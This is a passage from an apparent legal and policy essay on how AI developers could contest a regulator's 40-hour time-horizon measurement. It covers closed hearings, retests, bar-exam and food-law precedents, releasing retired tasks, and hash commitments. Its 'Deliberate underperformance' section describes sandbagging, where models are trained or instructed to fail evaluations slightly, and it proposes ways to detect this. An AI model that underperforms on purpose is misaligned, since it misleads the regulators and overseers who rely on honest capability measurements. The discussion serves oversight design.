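The firm can object that *Jifry* and *ZZ* concerned terrorism, while a test suite is only a measuring instrument. The public interest in stopping hijackers weighed heavily in *Jifry*. If the same procedure covered any test that works better when secret, regulators of many other industries could ask for it. British law also treats closed hearings as exceptional. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges couldn't introduce them into an ordinary civil claim without Parliament's authority. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then authorised them, but only for material whose disclosure would damage national security.

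In *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, Tomkins compares this procedure with an older one, public interest immunity. Under that doctrine, a judge who decides that a document must stay secret normally excludes it from the case, so neither side can use it. If the doctrine were applied to the 40-hour rule, it would keep a task secret but remove the agent's passes on that task from the calculation.

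The regulator replies that a leaked task can't be made secret again. An appeal court can correct a judge who wrongly withholds a task from the firm, but it can't undo a wrongful release, because the firm's engineers will already have seen the task. *ZZ* offers some support, because the judges' reasons for withholding evidence included the danger that disclosure would "seriously impede, or even prevent" the authorities' future work. The judges were discussing security services, but a leak would have a fairly similar effect on a test suite. European law also protects business secrets outside security cases. In *Varec v Belgium* (2008), about a contract for tank parts, the Court of Justice said that a review body could take a competitor's confidential information into account without necessarily showing it to the other side.

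Disclosure is indeed irreversible, but that is a reason to choose the readers carefully, not to exclude everyone who represents the firm. Disclosing a trade secret is just as irreversible, yet American courts regularly release trade secrets to an opponent's experts under protective orders. A regulator can also replace a disclosed task for a known price, unlike an informant who has been killed. The firm faces an irreversible loss too, because it can't recover the sales it loses while it waits for a ruling.

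National-security procedures fit a task that is dangerous in itself, such as breaking into a power company's network. For such a task, ex parte review with a special advocate and a court-appointed expert may be the best available procedure. For most other tasks, a sealed hearing protects the contents nearly as well and gives the judge someone to point out the regulator's mistakes. European rules for trade secret litigation go further by requiring access for at least one person from each party as well as its lawyers. Under the 40-hour rule, that person could be the firm's finance director or an in-house lawyer, but not an engineer who trains its models.

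## Retesting on fresh tasks

Unlike sealed review or private examination by a judge, a retest doesn't require anyone outside the regulator to read the disputed tasks. The regulator measures the same model again, so a firm that doubts its 41-hour result gets a second result to compare with the first, without having to argue about a scoring program it can't see. If the first result was due to chance, the second will probably differ.

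This works only for errors that change from one test to the next, and that depends largely on whether the regulator reuses its tasks.

### What a retest can catch

Rerunning the same tasks corrects only for luck in the agent's attempts, and luck plays a smaller role than one might expect. In METR's test of GPT-5, only about a third of the tasks near the model's horizon had some attempts that succeeded and some that failed, so a rerun could have changed little on the other tasks.

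METR in effect reran its original 170 tasks when it moved them to a new testing platform. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon went from 56 minutes to 59, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. The largest changes among the five models were about a third in either direction. On the revised suite of 228 tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 went from 116 minutes to 119. These differences include any effect of the new platform, so luck alone would probably produce smaller ones.

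Retesting on fresh tasks also shows how much the result depends on the regulator's choice of tasks, which is the main source of uncertainty in time horizons, according to a METR analysis. In the toy suite, suppose an agent always passes eight of the ten 10-hour tasks and two of the ten 160-hour tasks, and always fails the others. Its horizon is 40 hours, and every rerun on those tasks will give the same result. If the regulator then replaces the ten 160-hour tasks, and the new set happens to include three tasks the same agent can do, its horizon is 56 hours, or 29 hours if the set includes only one.

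With a fresh suite, the firm also doesn't have to prove that a particular task was faulty, because that task is no longer in the test. The new tasks will have their own faults, but on average these do little harm to the measurement unless most of them bias it in the same direction.

| Source of error | Same tasks again | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual runs | Reduced | Reduced |
| Unrepresentative choice of tasks | Repeated | Reduced |
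| One faulty or misrated task | Repeated | Removed, but new tasks may be faulty too |
| Human times that are all too long or too short | Repeated | Repeated |
| Disputed rule for cheating runs | Repeated | Repeated |
| Wrong curve or mistake in the code | Repeated | Repeated |

The last three errors come from the method, so no number of retests will reveal them. The mistake in METR's code that inflated horizons until March 2026 would also have inflated a retest in February. ErnestScribbler examined the possibility that every human time was wrong in the same direction. If so, timing the same sort of people on new tasks would repeat the error. A retest of GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised the same question of how to count cheating runs.

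Human graders can cause the same problem. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update includes a task in which models design evaluations for METR's staff to judge. If the same staff judged a fresh set of designs, their preferences would affect both the original result and the retest.

### Resitting the bar examination

American courts have accepted a second test as a substitute for seeing the first one. In the Seventh Circuit case *Whitfield v. Illinois Board of Law Examiners* (1974), LeRoy Whitfield had failed the Illinois bar examination five times. He had litigated cases for legal aid clinics and advised a police department, and he thought he could not really have failed. He asked to see his papers and compare them with model answers or successful applicants' answers.

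The federal appeals court assumed that due process gave him some protection but held that it didn't require this. Illinois offered the examination twice a year, and taking it again was an adequate way to expose a grading error. An examiner had also discussed his performance with him and marked some sample answers. The judges thought the papers would be nearly useless to him without an explanation of each grade, and several hundred applicants a year might want such an explanation.

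In the Fifth Circuit case *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), Black applicants who had failed the Georgia bar examination argued, among other things, that due process entitled them to a review of their grades. Judge Dyer answered that an "unqualified right" to retake the examination served the purposes of a hearing. He reasoned that a hearing would probably not be much faster than the next examination, which was at most six months away, or much better at finding errors. Even if arbitrary grading failed one in a hundred applicants who deserved to pass, he wrote, the chance of this happening to the same person on the original examination and two retakes was "literally one in a million".

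The figure is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is correct only if the three errors are independent. They may not be, because an examiner who dislikes an applicant's writing style will probably dislike it again six months later. The plaintiffs' main complaint was that the examination discriminated against Black applicants, all 40 of whom failed in July 1972. A resit would repeat such a fault too. The court rejected that complaint on other grounds, including evidence that examiners graded the papers by number without knowing who had written them. During the lawsuit, the plaintiffs also received every applicant's papers from the July examination, so they had some way to look for a fault in the whole examination.

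Later decisions have followed *Tyler*. The court in *Brewer v. Wegmann* held that unsuccessful applicants have no due process right to see their papers or have their grades reviewed. In 1994, the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled against an applicant under rules that forbade anyone to inspect the questions or answers after the exam. In *Puckett v. Alabama State Bar* (1992), the Supreme Court of Alabama noted that two federal appeals courts had already rejected the argument of a man who had failed the exam five times.

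An AI regulator has a stronger argument about speed than the bar examiners did, because METR can complete a measurement in as little as one to two weeks. The Seventh Circuit also cited the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for decisions that rest solely on tests, and read it to imply that further procedural protection is unnecessary where examinations are available.

The regulator has a weaker argument than Georgia's examiners that hearings would be too burdensome. The examiners were five practising lawyers who would have had to hold scores of hearings after each examination, whereas only a few firms are likely to contest a 40-hour limit each year. The Fifth Circuit also relied on the resit being available to everyone, and a regulator that could refuse a retest because it had run out of tasks would not offer the same protection.

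A law graduate who passes the bar exam on the sixth attempt may have learned more law between attempts, but an unchanged AI agent whose measured time horizon falls under 40 hours on the sixth attempt has probably just been lucky. The regulator therefore can't do as bar examiners do and accept a pass however many attempts it took.

### A second sample of sausage

European food law gives manufacturers a right to a second opinion. The European Court of Justice considered this right in *Steffensen* (2003). German inspectors took samples of veal and pork sausages from shops six times between 1997 and 1999, and laboratories reported that the sausages were of lower quality than labelled. The authorities fined Joachim Steffensen, who supervised the manufacturer's products, 500 marks.

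The inspectors had left a second sample at each shop, as German law required, but none of these reached the manufacturer. Shops usually kept them for only a month, so there might have been none left to test by the time the manufacturer learned of the results.

The Court held that Steffensen could rely on the right to a second opinion because it was meant to protect his right of appeal. But the laboratory results were not automatically inadmissible. The German judge had to ask whether they concerned a technical field that judges don't know and would probably be the main influence on the decision, as in *Mantovanelli*. If so, the judge had to ask whether Steffensen still had a real opportunity to comment on them. If using the results would make the hearing unfair, the judge had to exclude them.

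A 40-hour measurement would almost certainly be technical and dominant in this sense. A regulator applying EU law should therefore preserve both the model and a stock of unused tasks so that a second test remains possible. If it fails to keep either one, it may be unable to use the first result as evidence.

The current rule for food, Article 35 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 (EUR-Lex, 2025), lets a business get a second opinion, at its own expense, from another qualified expert who reviews the documents behind a test. If the business asks, inspectors must take a large enough sample for a second test where this is relevant, appropriate and technically feasible. Member states may also let a business that disputes the outcome ask another official laboratory to repeat the analysis. In Ireland, according to its food safety authority, FSAI, the business has ten working days after the second opinion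 to request the repeat analysis.

Article 35 is therefore a weaker precedent for secrecy than the bar cases. In those US cases, the resit replaced access to the papers, whereas the European right starts with a review of the documents, which a repeat analysis may follow. A regulator could cite Article 35 to show that retesting is a normal safeguard, but not to show that retesting removes the need for someone to examine the original test.

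The option of using another laboratory would also help with faults in the method. If a second evaluation body wrote its own tasks, hired its own people to time them and reviewed suspicious runs with its own staff, it would be less likely to repeat the regulator's mistakes. Under the same regulation, official laboratories must take part in comparison tests when their reference laboratory asks. AI evaluators could likewise measure the same public model every few months to see how much their results differ. But two evaluators with different tasks may get different horizons without either making a mistake, so the statute would have to define the kind of work precisely enough for both to test the same thing.

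### The odds near 40 hours

To calculate how much a retest helps, one needs to know how much results vary. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. If the errors are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measured horizon follows a bell curve, the standard error in log hours is:

(log 40 − log 5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.53

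The fit is approximate, since the upper end of the interval is 3.5 times the central estimate, while the central estimate is 2.3 times the lower end. The standard error differs for other models. Cotra reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a standard error of about 0.64.

With a standard error of 0.53, two tests of one agent on independently chosen tasks would differ by a factor of 1.66 or more half the time. A result of 41 hours on the first test and 25 on the second would therefore be unsurprising.

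Suppose an agent's true horizon, the average that endless testing would settle on in log hours, is h. The chance that one test puts it above the limit is:

P = Φ((log h − log 40) / 0.53)

The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. For an agent with a true time horizon of 30 hours, the bracket is −0.54 and P is 29%, so nearly three in ten such agents would wrongly need a licence. For an agent with a true time horizon of 80 hours, the bracket is 1.31 and P is 90%, so about one in ten would be wrongly exempted.

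The effect of a retest depends on how the statute combines the results:

| Rule | 30-hour agent wrongly needs a licence | 80-hour agent escapes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One test | 29% | 10% |
| Two tests, average counts | 22% | 3% |
| Second test only if the first is above 40 hours, average counts | 15% | 11% |
| Two tests, licence only if both are above 40 hours | 9% | 18% |
| Three tests, any result below 40 hours is enough | 3% | 26% |
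| Five tests, any result below 40 hours is enough | 0.2% | 39% |

If a firm needs a licence only when two tests both measure its agent's time horizon above 40 hours, a single result below 40 exempts it. Each further test under that rule gives the firm another chance at exemption. With seven tests, an agent with a true time horizon of 80 hours, twice the limit for unlicensed agents, is more likely than not to be exempted.

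Averaging two tests every time makes both mistakes less common. But a firm with a 35-hour result won't ask for another test, so in practice only firms with results above the limit will use a right to a retest. Averaging only on request helps the 30-hour agent more than averaging every time, because a first result below the limit stands. The 80-hour agent's chance of a final result below the limit is about the same as with a single test.

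The regulator could remove this imbalance by automatically running a second test whenever the first result is between 20 and 80 hours. If it averaged the two results, 22% of 30-hour agents would wrongly need a licence and 3% of 80-hour agents would wrongly avoid one, the same as if it tested every agent twice. Agents measured at 5 or 400 hours would need only one test. This seems the best of these rules if the regulator has enough tasks. If it has few, a reasonable second choice is to allow one retest at the firm's request and use the average of the two results.

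The statute also has to define "average". If an agent's time horizon is measured at 60 hours and then at 25, the firm needs a licence under the ordinary average (42.5 hours) but not under the geometric mean (38.7 hours), which averages the logarithms. The calculations above use the geometric mean because the errors are roughly symmetrical in log hours.

These percentages assume that the errors in the two tests are independent. That is plausible if the regulator builds a large pool of tasks and divides it at random between the tests, although each task family must go entirely to one test so that near-copies don't appear in both. The assumption would be wrong if the second test reran the same tasks. If half the variance in results came from causes common to both tests, averaging would lower the 30-hour agent's risk only from 29% to 27%.

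If an error affects every test equally, retesting can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a mistake in the human times makes an agent with a true time horizon of 30 hours measure 45 hours on average. The agent has a 59% chance of needing a licence after one test, 62% if two tests are averaged, and 76% if ten are, because averaging makes the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake. Firms should therefore still be able to challenge the method using the published code and data, even after a retest confirms the result.

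### Deliberate underperformance

A firm that gets a 41-hour result and asks for a retest has an incentive to make its model do slightly worse the second time. In the toy suite, one extra failure in the 60 runs on 160-hour tasks is enough to lower the horizon from 40 hours to 38, and nobody could distinguish it from bad luck.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may "deliberately train models to subvert dangerous capabilities evaluations". In its experiment, a red team prepared five models to test whether a blue team could detect underperformance that appears only under certain conditions. The red team could also give the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might cause a false alarm. A regulator would have a similar problem, because strange behaviour in a transcript doesn't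 prove that a model is holding back.

A firm might not even have to retrain its model to make it underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study that measured models' normal accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, then instructed them to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to underperforming when instructed, and several commercial models underperformed markedly. The study suggests that a regulator should worry about the instructions a model receives as well as its training. It doesn't show that an agent could aim for a 39-hour horizon, because failing a week-long project convincingly is harder than answering a short question wrongly.

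The regulator should therefore retest the same frozen model. Before it learns the first result, the firm should freeze the weights, the settings, and any instructions or filters that its servers add to the regulator's requests. It could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the weights, which an inspector could later compare with the file on the firm's servers. But the hash can't prove that this file produced the answers, so the regulator would have more assurance if it ran both tests on computers it controlled.

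If the firm hosts the model, the regulator can look for changes by mixing some of the original tasks into the retest without counting them towards the new horizon. Runs on the same task usually have the same outcome, so an unchanged agent should repeat most of its earlier results. If it now fails long tasks that it passed six times out of six, the regulator should investigate before accepting the new figure. This check would miss a model that held back only on tasks its developer hadn't seen.

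A low score is also much easier to fake than a high one, because an agent can deliberately fail a task it is able to do, whereas it would have to cheat to complete a 160-hour task beyond its ability. If the regulator can't confirm that the model is unchanged, it shouldn't average a high first result with a low second one.

Freezing the model also protects the firm, because the regulator can't compare the first version with a stronger one released a month later. A firm can legitimately stay below the limit by permanently weakening its agent and selling only that version, but the weaker agent is a different product and needs its own first measurement.

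### The supply of fresh tasks

A retest can take one to two weeks only if the tasks are ready, and long tasks are the hardest to keep in reserve. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's November update that models' research abilities "are getting harder to measure". If a regulator waited for a firm to complain before writing and timing 160-hour tasks, people would need at least four weeks for the timing alone.

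The regulator could instead build two suites at once and keep one in reserve. Putting all the tasks into one larger test would work as well statistically. When METR roughly doubled its stock of long tasks in January, the standard error implied by its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 0.62 to 0.37, which is about as precise as averaging two tests that each have a standard error of 0.53. But most agents won't be near 40 hours, so with a reserve the regulator can settle their cases without exposing the second half of its tasks.

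A retest through an API sends another suite of tasks to the firm's servers. Those tasks are no longer safely fresh for that firm's next model, but they are still fresh for a rival's unless they leak. The regulator should therefore record which firms' servers have handled which tasks. It could then use one reserve suite for several firms, and the number of new tasks it needed would depend more on how often each firm released a model near the limit than on the number of firms. The regulator must also be able to make the old and new suites comparable for the retest to work.

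Under Article 35, the food business pays for its second opinion, and a large AI developer could afford to do the same. But timing a suite with 30 long tasks for the reserve would cost about $1.9 million on the earlier assumptions, and having to pay that might stop a small developer from contesting a mistaken result. The regulator could instead spread the cost of the reserve across all licence fees and charge the developer only for running the test.

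The number of retests has to be limited to preserve the tasks and to stop firms from retrying until they get lucky. One retest is probably enough if the average of the results is binding. But a regulator that promises a retest in place of access to the tasks must keep a fresh suite available for every firm entitled to a retest. If the regulator runs out of fresh suites, the argument from *Tyler* no longer applies, and the firm's outside experts should be allowed to read the original tasks.

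## Releasing tasks after they are retired

A regulator keeps a task secret so that it can use the task again. Once the task is retired, the regulator can publish it, and the firm's engineers, rivals, academics and anyone else can check it for mistakes. But by then the result will already have taken effect. A firm with a 41-hour agent might be subject to a licence requirement for a year or more before it could read the task that put the agent over the limit.

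### What the regulator would publish

The regulator retires a task when it decides never to use it again in a binding measurement. It should set a deadline for retiring each task when it first uses the task, because officials who could choose the date later might protect a doubtful task by never retiring it. They would still need to retire some tasks before the deadline, for example after a leak.

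The published task-level results identify tasks only by code number, so on retirement the regulator would publish what each number stood for:

| Released | To whom | What a firm could then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and files | Everyone | The instructions were ambiguous |
| Scoring program and a correct solution | Everyone | The program accepts unfinished work or rejects correct work |
| Records of the people timed, without names | Everyone | The rated length is wrong |
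| Transcripts of the firm's own agent | That firm | Reviewers misjudged a run |
| Transcripts of other firms' agents | Each firm its own, with a summary for everyone | Reviewers treated similar runs differently |

Transcripts need separate treatment because they may include a model's raw chain of thought, and a developer wouldn't want rivals to train on it. A few dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a power company's network, should stay secret even after they are retired, so experts working under seal or a judge would have to settle disputes about them.

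A firm should be able to reopen its result only on grounds it couldn't have raised earlier. It could have disputed the choice of curve as soon as it had the code and the task-level results, but it couldn't have objected to an ambiguous sentence in instructions it hadn't seen.

### Two pyramids and a rolling circle

American admissions tests provide the best evidence of what people can find when test questions are released after use. In 1979 New York passed a law covering college admissions tests that applicants pay to take. Under the law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, a test company must file the questions, accepted answers and scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. Test takers can then get a copy of the questions and their own answers. The law applied only in New York, but it led the College Board, which sponsors the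 SAT, and other test makers to adopt disclosure policies nationwide, according to Education Week (1991).

In October 1980, 830,000 high school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question showed two pyramids, one with four faces and the other with five, and asked how many exposed faces the solid would have if they were joined at a triangular face. Joining them hides two of the nine faces, so the official answer was seven. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, showed that the answer was five, because in two places a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other and the two become a single face.

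The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, accepted Lowen's answer. It changed almost 250,000 scores and spent $110,000 on postage and other expenses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. A hobbyist's website, Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, gives the number of raised scores as 240,000.

ETS missed the mistake even though, according to the Harvard Crimson, it inspected each SAT question at least 30 times over 18 months before using it. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, analysed the answers of almost 830,000 students and found that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake. A firm contesting a time horizon would have much less data (six runs of its agent on each task, plus the results of some other agents), so someone would have to read the task to find such a fault.

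A similar mistake came to light in May 1982. An SAT question asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The intended answer was three, but the correct answer is four, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn. Three New York students each proved this, and four was not among the choices. The College Board dropped the question and began rescoring 300,000 tests within about a month of the exam, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). The error was the fourth found in the SAT in two years.

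Releasing tasks after they are retired would matter more for AI than it did for the SAT. Human candidates see the questions on the day of the test, so hundreds of thousands of people read a flawed one even if the test maker never publishes it. When an AI agent takes a test, the firm's staff don't have to read the tasks, and they can't if the regulator has had logging turned off.

New York also requires test companies to keep a file of letters challenging test questions, along with the companies' replies, and to show it to anyone who asks. An AI regulator could keep a similar file on retired tasks. Other firms could then see which faults earlier challengers had found and whether the regulator had a convincing answer.

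### The medical colleges' challenge

The Association of American Medical Colleges runs the MCAT, the admissions test for medical schools. It had never published the test's questions, except for one practice test that had already leaked. It sued in 1979, arguing that New York's law conflicted with its copyright. A federal judge agreed in 1990. He found that the association couldn't reuse questions after disclosing them, so the law would seriously damage the value of its tests.

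The Second Circuit reversed that ruling in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991). It held that the judge should not have decided without a trial, because experts disagreed about whether disclosed questions were useless. Walter Haney, an education researcher at Boston College, had testified that the association might be able to reuse them. He cited a study of an English-language test, which predicted that the effect of disclosure would shrink to almost nothing as the pool of released tests grew. He also described ways to adjust scores for any remaining advantage. The court thought the law's aims might make it reasonable to expect the association to change how it worked.

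Haney's argument is plausible for people, since an applicant can't memorise thousands of old questions, but it is much weaker for AI, because a developer can train a model on every task the regulator has released. If the experiments on reworded test items apply to agent tasks, this training could also raise the model's scores on similar tasks that are still secret.

The court sent the case back for trial but barred New York from enforcing the law against the association in the meantime, and the association had never yet had to comply. New York's law now requires only one MCAT form every four years. The exceptions for other tests are milder. A company can delay filing a form that few people take for up to three years, and the College Board can satisfy the law by disclosing four forms in a year with seven or more regular SAT sittings. The legislature probably had reason to compromise, because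 the College Board's president complained in Education Week (1990) that the law had "caused us to restrict services for New York students".

Copyright could also keep an AI regulator from publishing retired tasks that it bought from contractors. Judge Mahoney, who dissented in part, thought a state could require a test's author to give up a limited amount of copyright protection in return for permission to run the test there, but the majority did not adopt that view. A regulator can avoid the question by buying the right to publish each task once the task is retired.

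### A fingerprint of each task

A firm that reads a retired task needs to know that its agent attempted the same version. Without a hash commitment, the regulator could fix an ambiguous instruction before publishing the task, and the firm would not see the fault.

Before testing, the regulator puts a task's instructions, files, scoring program, solution and human completion time into a single archive and adds a long random number. It runs the archive through a hash function, such as SHA-256, and publishes the resulting 64-character fingerprint. After retiring the task, the regulator publishes the archive, including the random number. Anyone can then run the same function on the archive, and if the result matches the published fingerprint, nobody has altered the task since.

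Suppose ETS had published a SHA-256 fingerprint of its official answer to the pyramid question before the exam. The fingerprint of the character 7 begins 7902699b, and that of the character 5 begins ef2d127d. If ETS had later pretended that its answer had always been 5, anyone could have shown this was false.

Students could also have used that fingerprint to cheat, by calculating the fingerprint of each digit from 1 to 9 and seeing which one matched. The random number prevents this because nobody can guess it. It would also prevent a developer from confirming that a leaked file was one of the regulator's tasks.

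The check would have succeeded for the answer 7, even though 7 was wrong, because a fingerprint can prove that a task is unchanged but not that it is a good task.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare a commitment to a sealed document held in a safe place. They suggest publishing the commitment somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. They note that an agency can still publish a fingerprint that it cannot later match to a file, or destroy the file. An observer would then know that the agency had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight body could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. Under the 40-hour rule, the oversight body could disregard every pass on a task that the regulator failed to produce.

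Commitments leave other ways to manipulate a result. A regulator could publish fingerprints for 300 tasks, run them all and count only the 230 that gave the horizon it wanted, so it should also publish the list of tasks that will count. If it has to fix a task during testing, as METR sometimes does, it should publish a new fingerprint and keep both versions. Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools can't guarantee an unbiased decision, because the causes of bias are often outside the code. A time horizon measurement has the same weakness, since a suite made up mostly of tasks that one firm's agent happens to do well would pass every fingerprint check.

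A regulator could prove more before a task retires by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes a benchmark called P4Bench that uses such proofs to keep its answers private while letting the public check them. A regulator might prove that its committed scoring program passed a particular submission. That would catch a clerical error or a dishonest official, but not a scoring program that accepts unfinished work. The proofs can also take a lot of computing power, and a week-long software task has far more to check than a short answer.

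### AI benchmarks that release old questions

Some AI benchmarks already publish their questions on a schedule. LiveBench adds new questions every month and publishes its test questions after evaluation. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) credits this practice with slowing leakage but notes that it depends on one team's continued effort. The paper proposes PeerBench, a system that would retire a fixed share of its questions in every round. PeerBench could release retired questions for research but would never use them again to score a model. The people who write the tests would publish fingerprints of the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random selection for others to check.

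A random selection of tasks could help a firm even if it left out the task that decided the firm's result. If outsiders find serious faults in six of 20 tasks chosen at random, a court has good reason to doubt the other 210. The court would have much less reason if the regulator had chosen the 20 itself.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests releasing test items after a fixed embargo, such as one evaluation cycle. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that rules that depend on benchmarks should require openness about how people design and check the tests, but not necessarily about the questions still in use. It would also make organisations that use a benchmark to claim compliance disclose the date of its last substantive update and whether anyone has tested it for contamination.

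Commitments are still far from standard practice. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical policy, publishes 30 of its questions and withholds 112. Models scored slightly lower on the public questions, but the paper says that this difference is not a test of contamination, and that such a test would need a published fingerprint of the withheld questions or a canary string, a unique piece of text that reveals when a model has trained on a file.

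LiveBench's monthly schedule would be too fast for the 40-hour rule, because timing people on a 160-hour task takes at least four weeks by itself.

### What each release costs

Publishing a task also reveals something about the other tasks in its family. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. If the regulator published one task from each of ten average families, it would reduce the value of about 29 tasks but let outsiders check only ten. It should therefore retire and publish whole families together, so that outsiders can check all 29.

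Released tasks will also end up in training data. A regulator could ask developers not to train on them, as METR does, and could add a canary string to the tasks. But a developer could remove the string, and paraphrases wouldn't contain it. The regulator should assume that every later model has seen every retired task.

The regulator has to choose between a long wait and a high bill. Suppose it has 30 long tasks and always replaces the oldest quarter. The table uses the earlier estimate of $64,000 to time four people on a 160-hour task, and assumes that horizons continue to double every 3.6 months:

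| A quarter of the long tasks retires every | Longest wait for a task to be released | Growth in horizons during that wait | Timing cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1 year | 10 times | $1.9 million |
| 6 months | 2 years | 100 times | $960,000 |
| 12 months | 4 years | 10,000 times | $480,000 |

The last growth figure is not a forecast, but even the shortest release schedule is slow. After a year's wait, a leading firm's newest agent would probably need a licence even if the old tasks turned out to be flawed. Correcting the old measurement would still matter if the firm kept selling the old agent as a cheaper product, and it would matter more to a smaller developer whose best agent still had a time horizon near 40 hours.

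The regulator could shorten the wait by letting a firm pay to retire tasks early. If the task-level results show that two long tasks put the agent over the limit, replacing the timings for those two would cost about $128,000. If each belonged to a family of three long tasks, replacing the timings for both families would cost $384,000, which a large developer would gladly pay to keep a product on the market. The regulator should allow this only for tasks that could change the outcome, so that rich firms can't use up the suite. It should also refund a firm that proves a fault, so that small firms with valid objections can afford to pursue them.

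### Freedom of information requests

A firm, a rival or a journalist might use a freedom of information law to request a task before it is retired. In the United States, anyone can make such a request to a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and none fits a secret AI task well.

Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2, for internal personnel rules, to withhold material that would help people evade the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about explosives stored at a naval base, the Supreme Court limited this exemption to matters such as hiring and employee relations. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from others. It might cover tasks bought from a contractor, but not tasks written by the regulator's own staff. Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement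 techniques if their release could help people evade the law. Releasing test tasks could do that, but the regulator would have to persuade a court that a licensing test counts as law enforcement.

The regulator's most useful precedent may be *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). A law student wanted the Federal Reserve's instructions for trading government securities as soon as the Fed adopted them. The Fed published them about a month later, when they were no longer in effect. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 5, which covers privileged internal documents, could permit a short delay if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests. The Court thus accepted that the government may keep a document secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards, although a test task isn't commercial information in the same sense and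 a delay of two years isn't short.

Congress could settle the matter under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. The licensing statute would have to require secrecy or set criteria for it, and expressly cite the exemption. Congress could borrow wording from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which exempts examination questions requested "prior to the final administration of such questions", so the protection ends when a question is retired.

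EU law could produce a similar result. Under Regulation 1049/2001, an EU institution can refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The refusal can last only as long as the document's content justifies it. The Commission could therefore justify keeping a task secret more easily while it is in use than after it is retired.

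### What a late correction can change

A late correction helps most if the decision based on the old result can still change. Education Week (2006) reports that after the College Board corrected some SAT scores in 2006, Rutgers University admitted seven more students and gave scholarships to two others. The pyramid question had also appeared in a 1979 SAT. According to Math Lair, ETS raised the scores of people who had taken that test as juniors but did not change the seniors' scores, presumably because colleges had already accepted or rejected the seniors.

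If an agent's corrected horizon is below 40 hours, the AI firm should no longer need a licence for it, and should have its fees refunded and any penalty for selling the agent without a licence cancelled. The firm would find it harder to get compensation for lost sales. The US government has accepted liability for many kinds of negligence by its employees, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion. A firm that sues an EU institution has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law. An honest mistake in a scoring program might not qualify for compensation under either rule, so a legislature that wants to compensate firms should provide for it in the licensing statute.

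The regulator also has to keep enough material to correct the measured time horizon. If the scoring program was faulty, the regulator can run a repaired version on the work the agent submitted. If the instructions were ambiguous, the agent has to attempt a repaired task, so the regulator needs a frozen copy of the model. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A model frozen before a task's release can't have trained on the published version, so a rerun would still be fair.

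Some corrections will raise a horizon. Suppose an agent passed 80% of its runs on the toy suite's 10-hour tasks and 10 of 60 on the 160-hour tasks, for a horizon of 36 hours. If the release of one 160-hour task shows that it rejected correct work in all six of the agent's runs, the agent has 16 passes and a horizon of about 50 hours. *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that the College Board rescored the test after a Maryland teacher found a flawed grammar question, but changed only the scores that improved. That was generous to students and did the public little harm. A licensing regulator that made only the corrections that favour developers would leave a 50-hour agent unlicensed. It should therefore apply higher figures too, but only from the date of the correction, with time for the firm to get its licence and no penalty for earlier sales.

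Reopening results also has to stop at some point. Lawrence Denenberg, a graduate student at Harvard, proved that the pyramid question had a third correct answer, eight, which comes from placing one pyramid inside the other. ETS agreed but refused to change the scores again. An AI regulator could give everyone three months after a task's release to report faults, and then correct all the affected results together.

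## Running a whole contest: interim limits, burden of proof and order of steps

These procedures won't help a firm much if its agent has to stay off the market until they finish, or if the firm has to prove a fault in tasks it can't read. The statute therefore has to settle what happens to the agent during the contest, who has to prove what, and how often either side can ask for another measurement.

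### Whether the limit applies during the contest

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered New York's suspension of a harness racing trainer's licence because of one laboratory test. Two days after a race on 22 June 1976, officials told the trainer, John Barchi, that a urine test had found a drug in his horse. He said he knew nothing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim. The state still suspended his licence for 15 days from 10 July. He could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The law set no deadline for the hearing, and the racing board could take another 30 days after it to decide.

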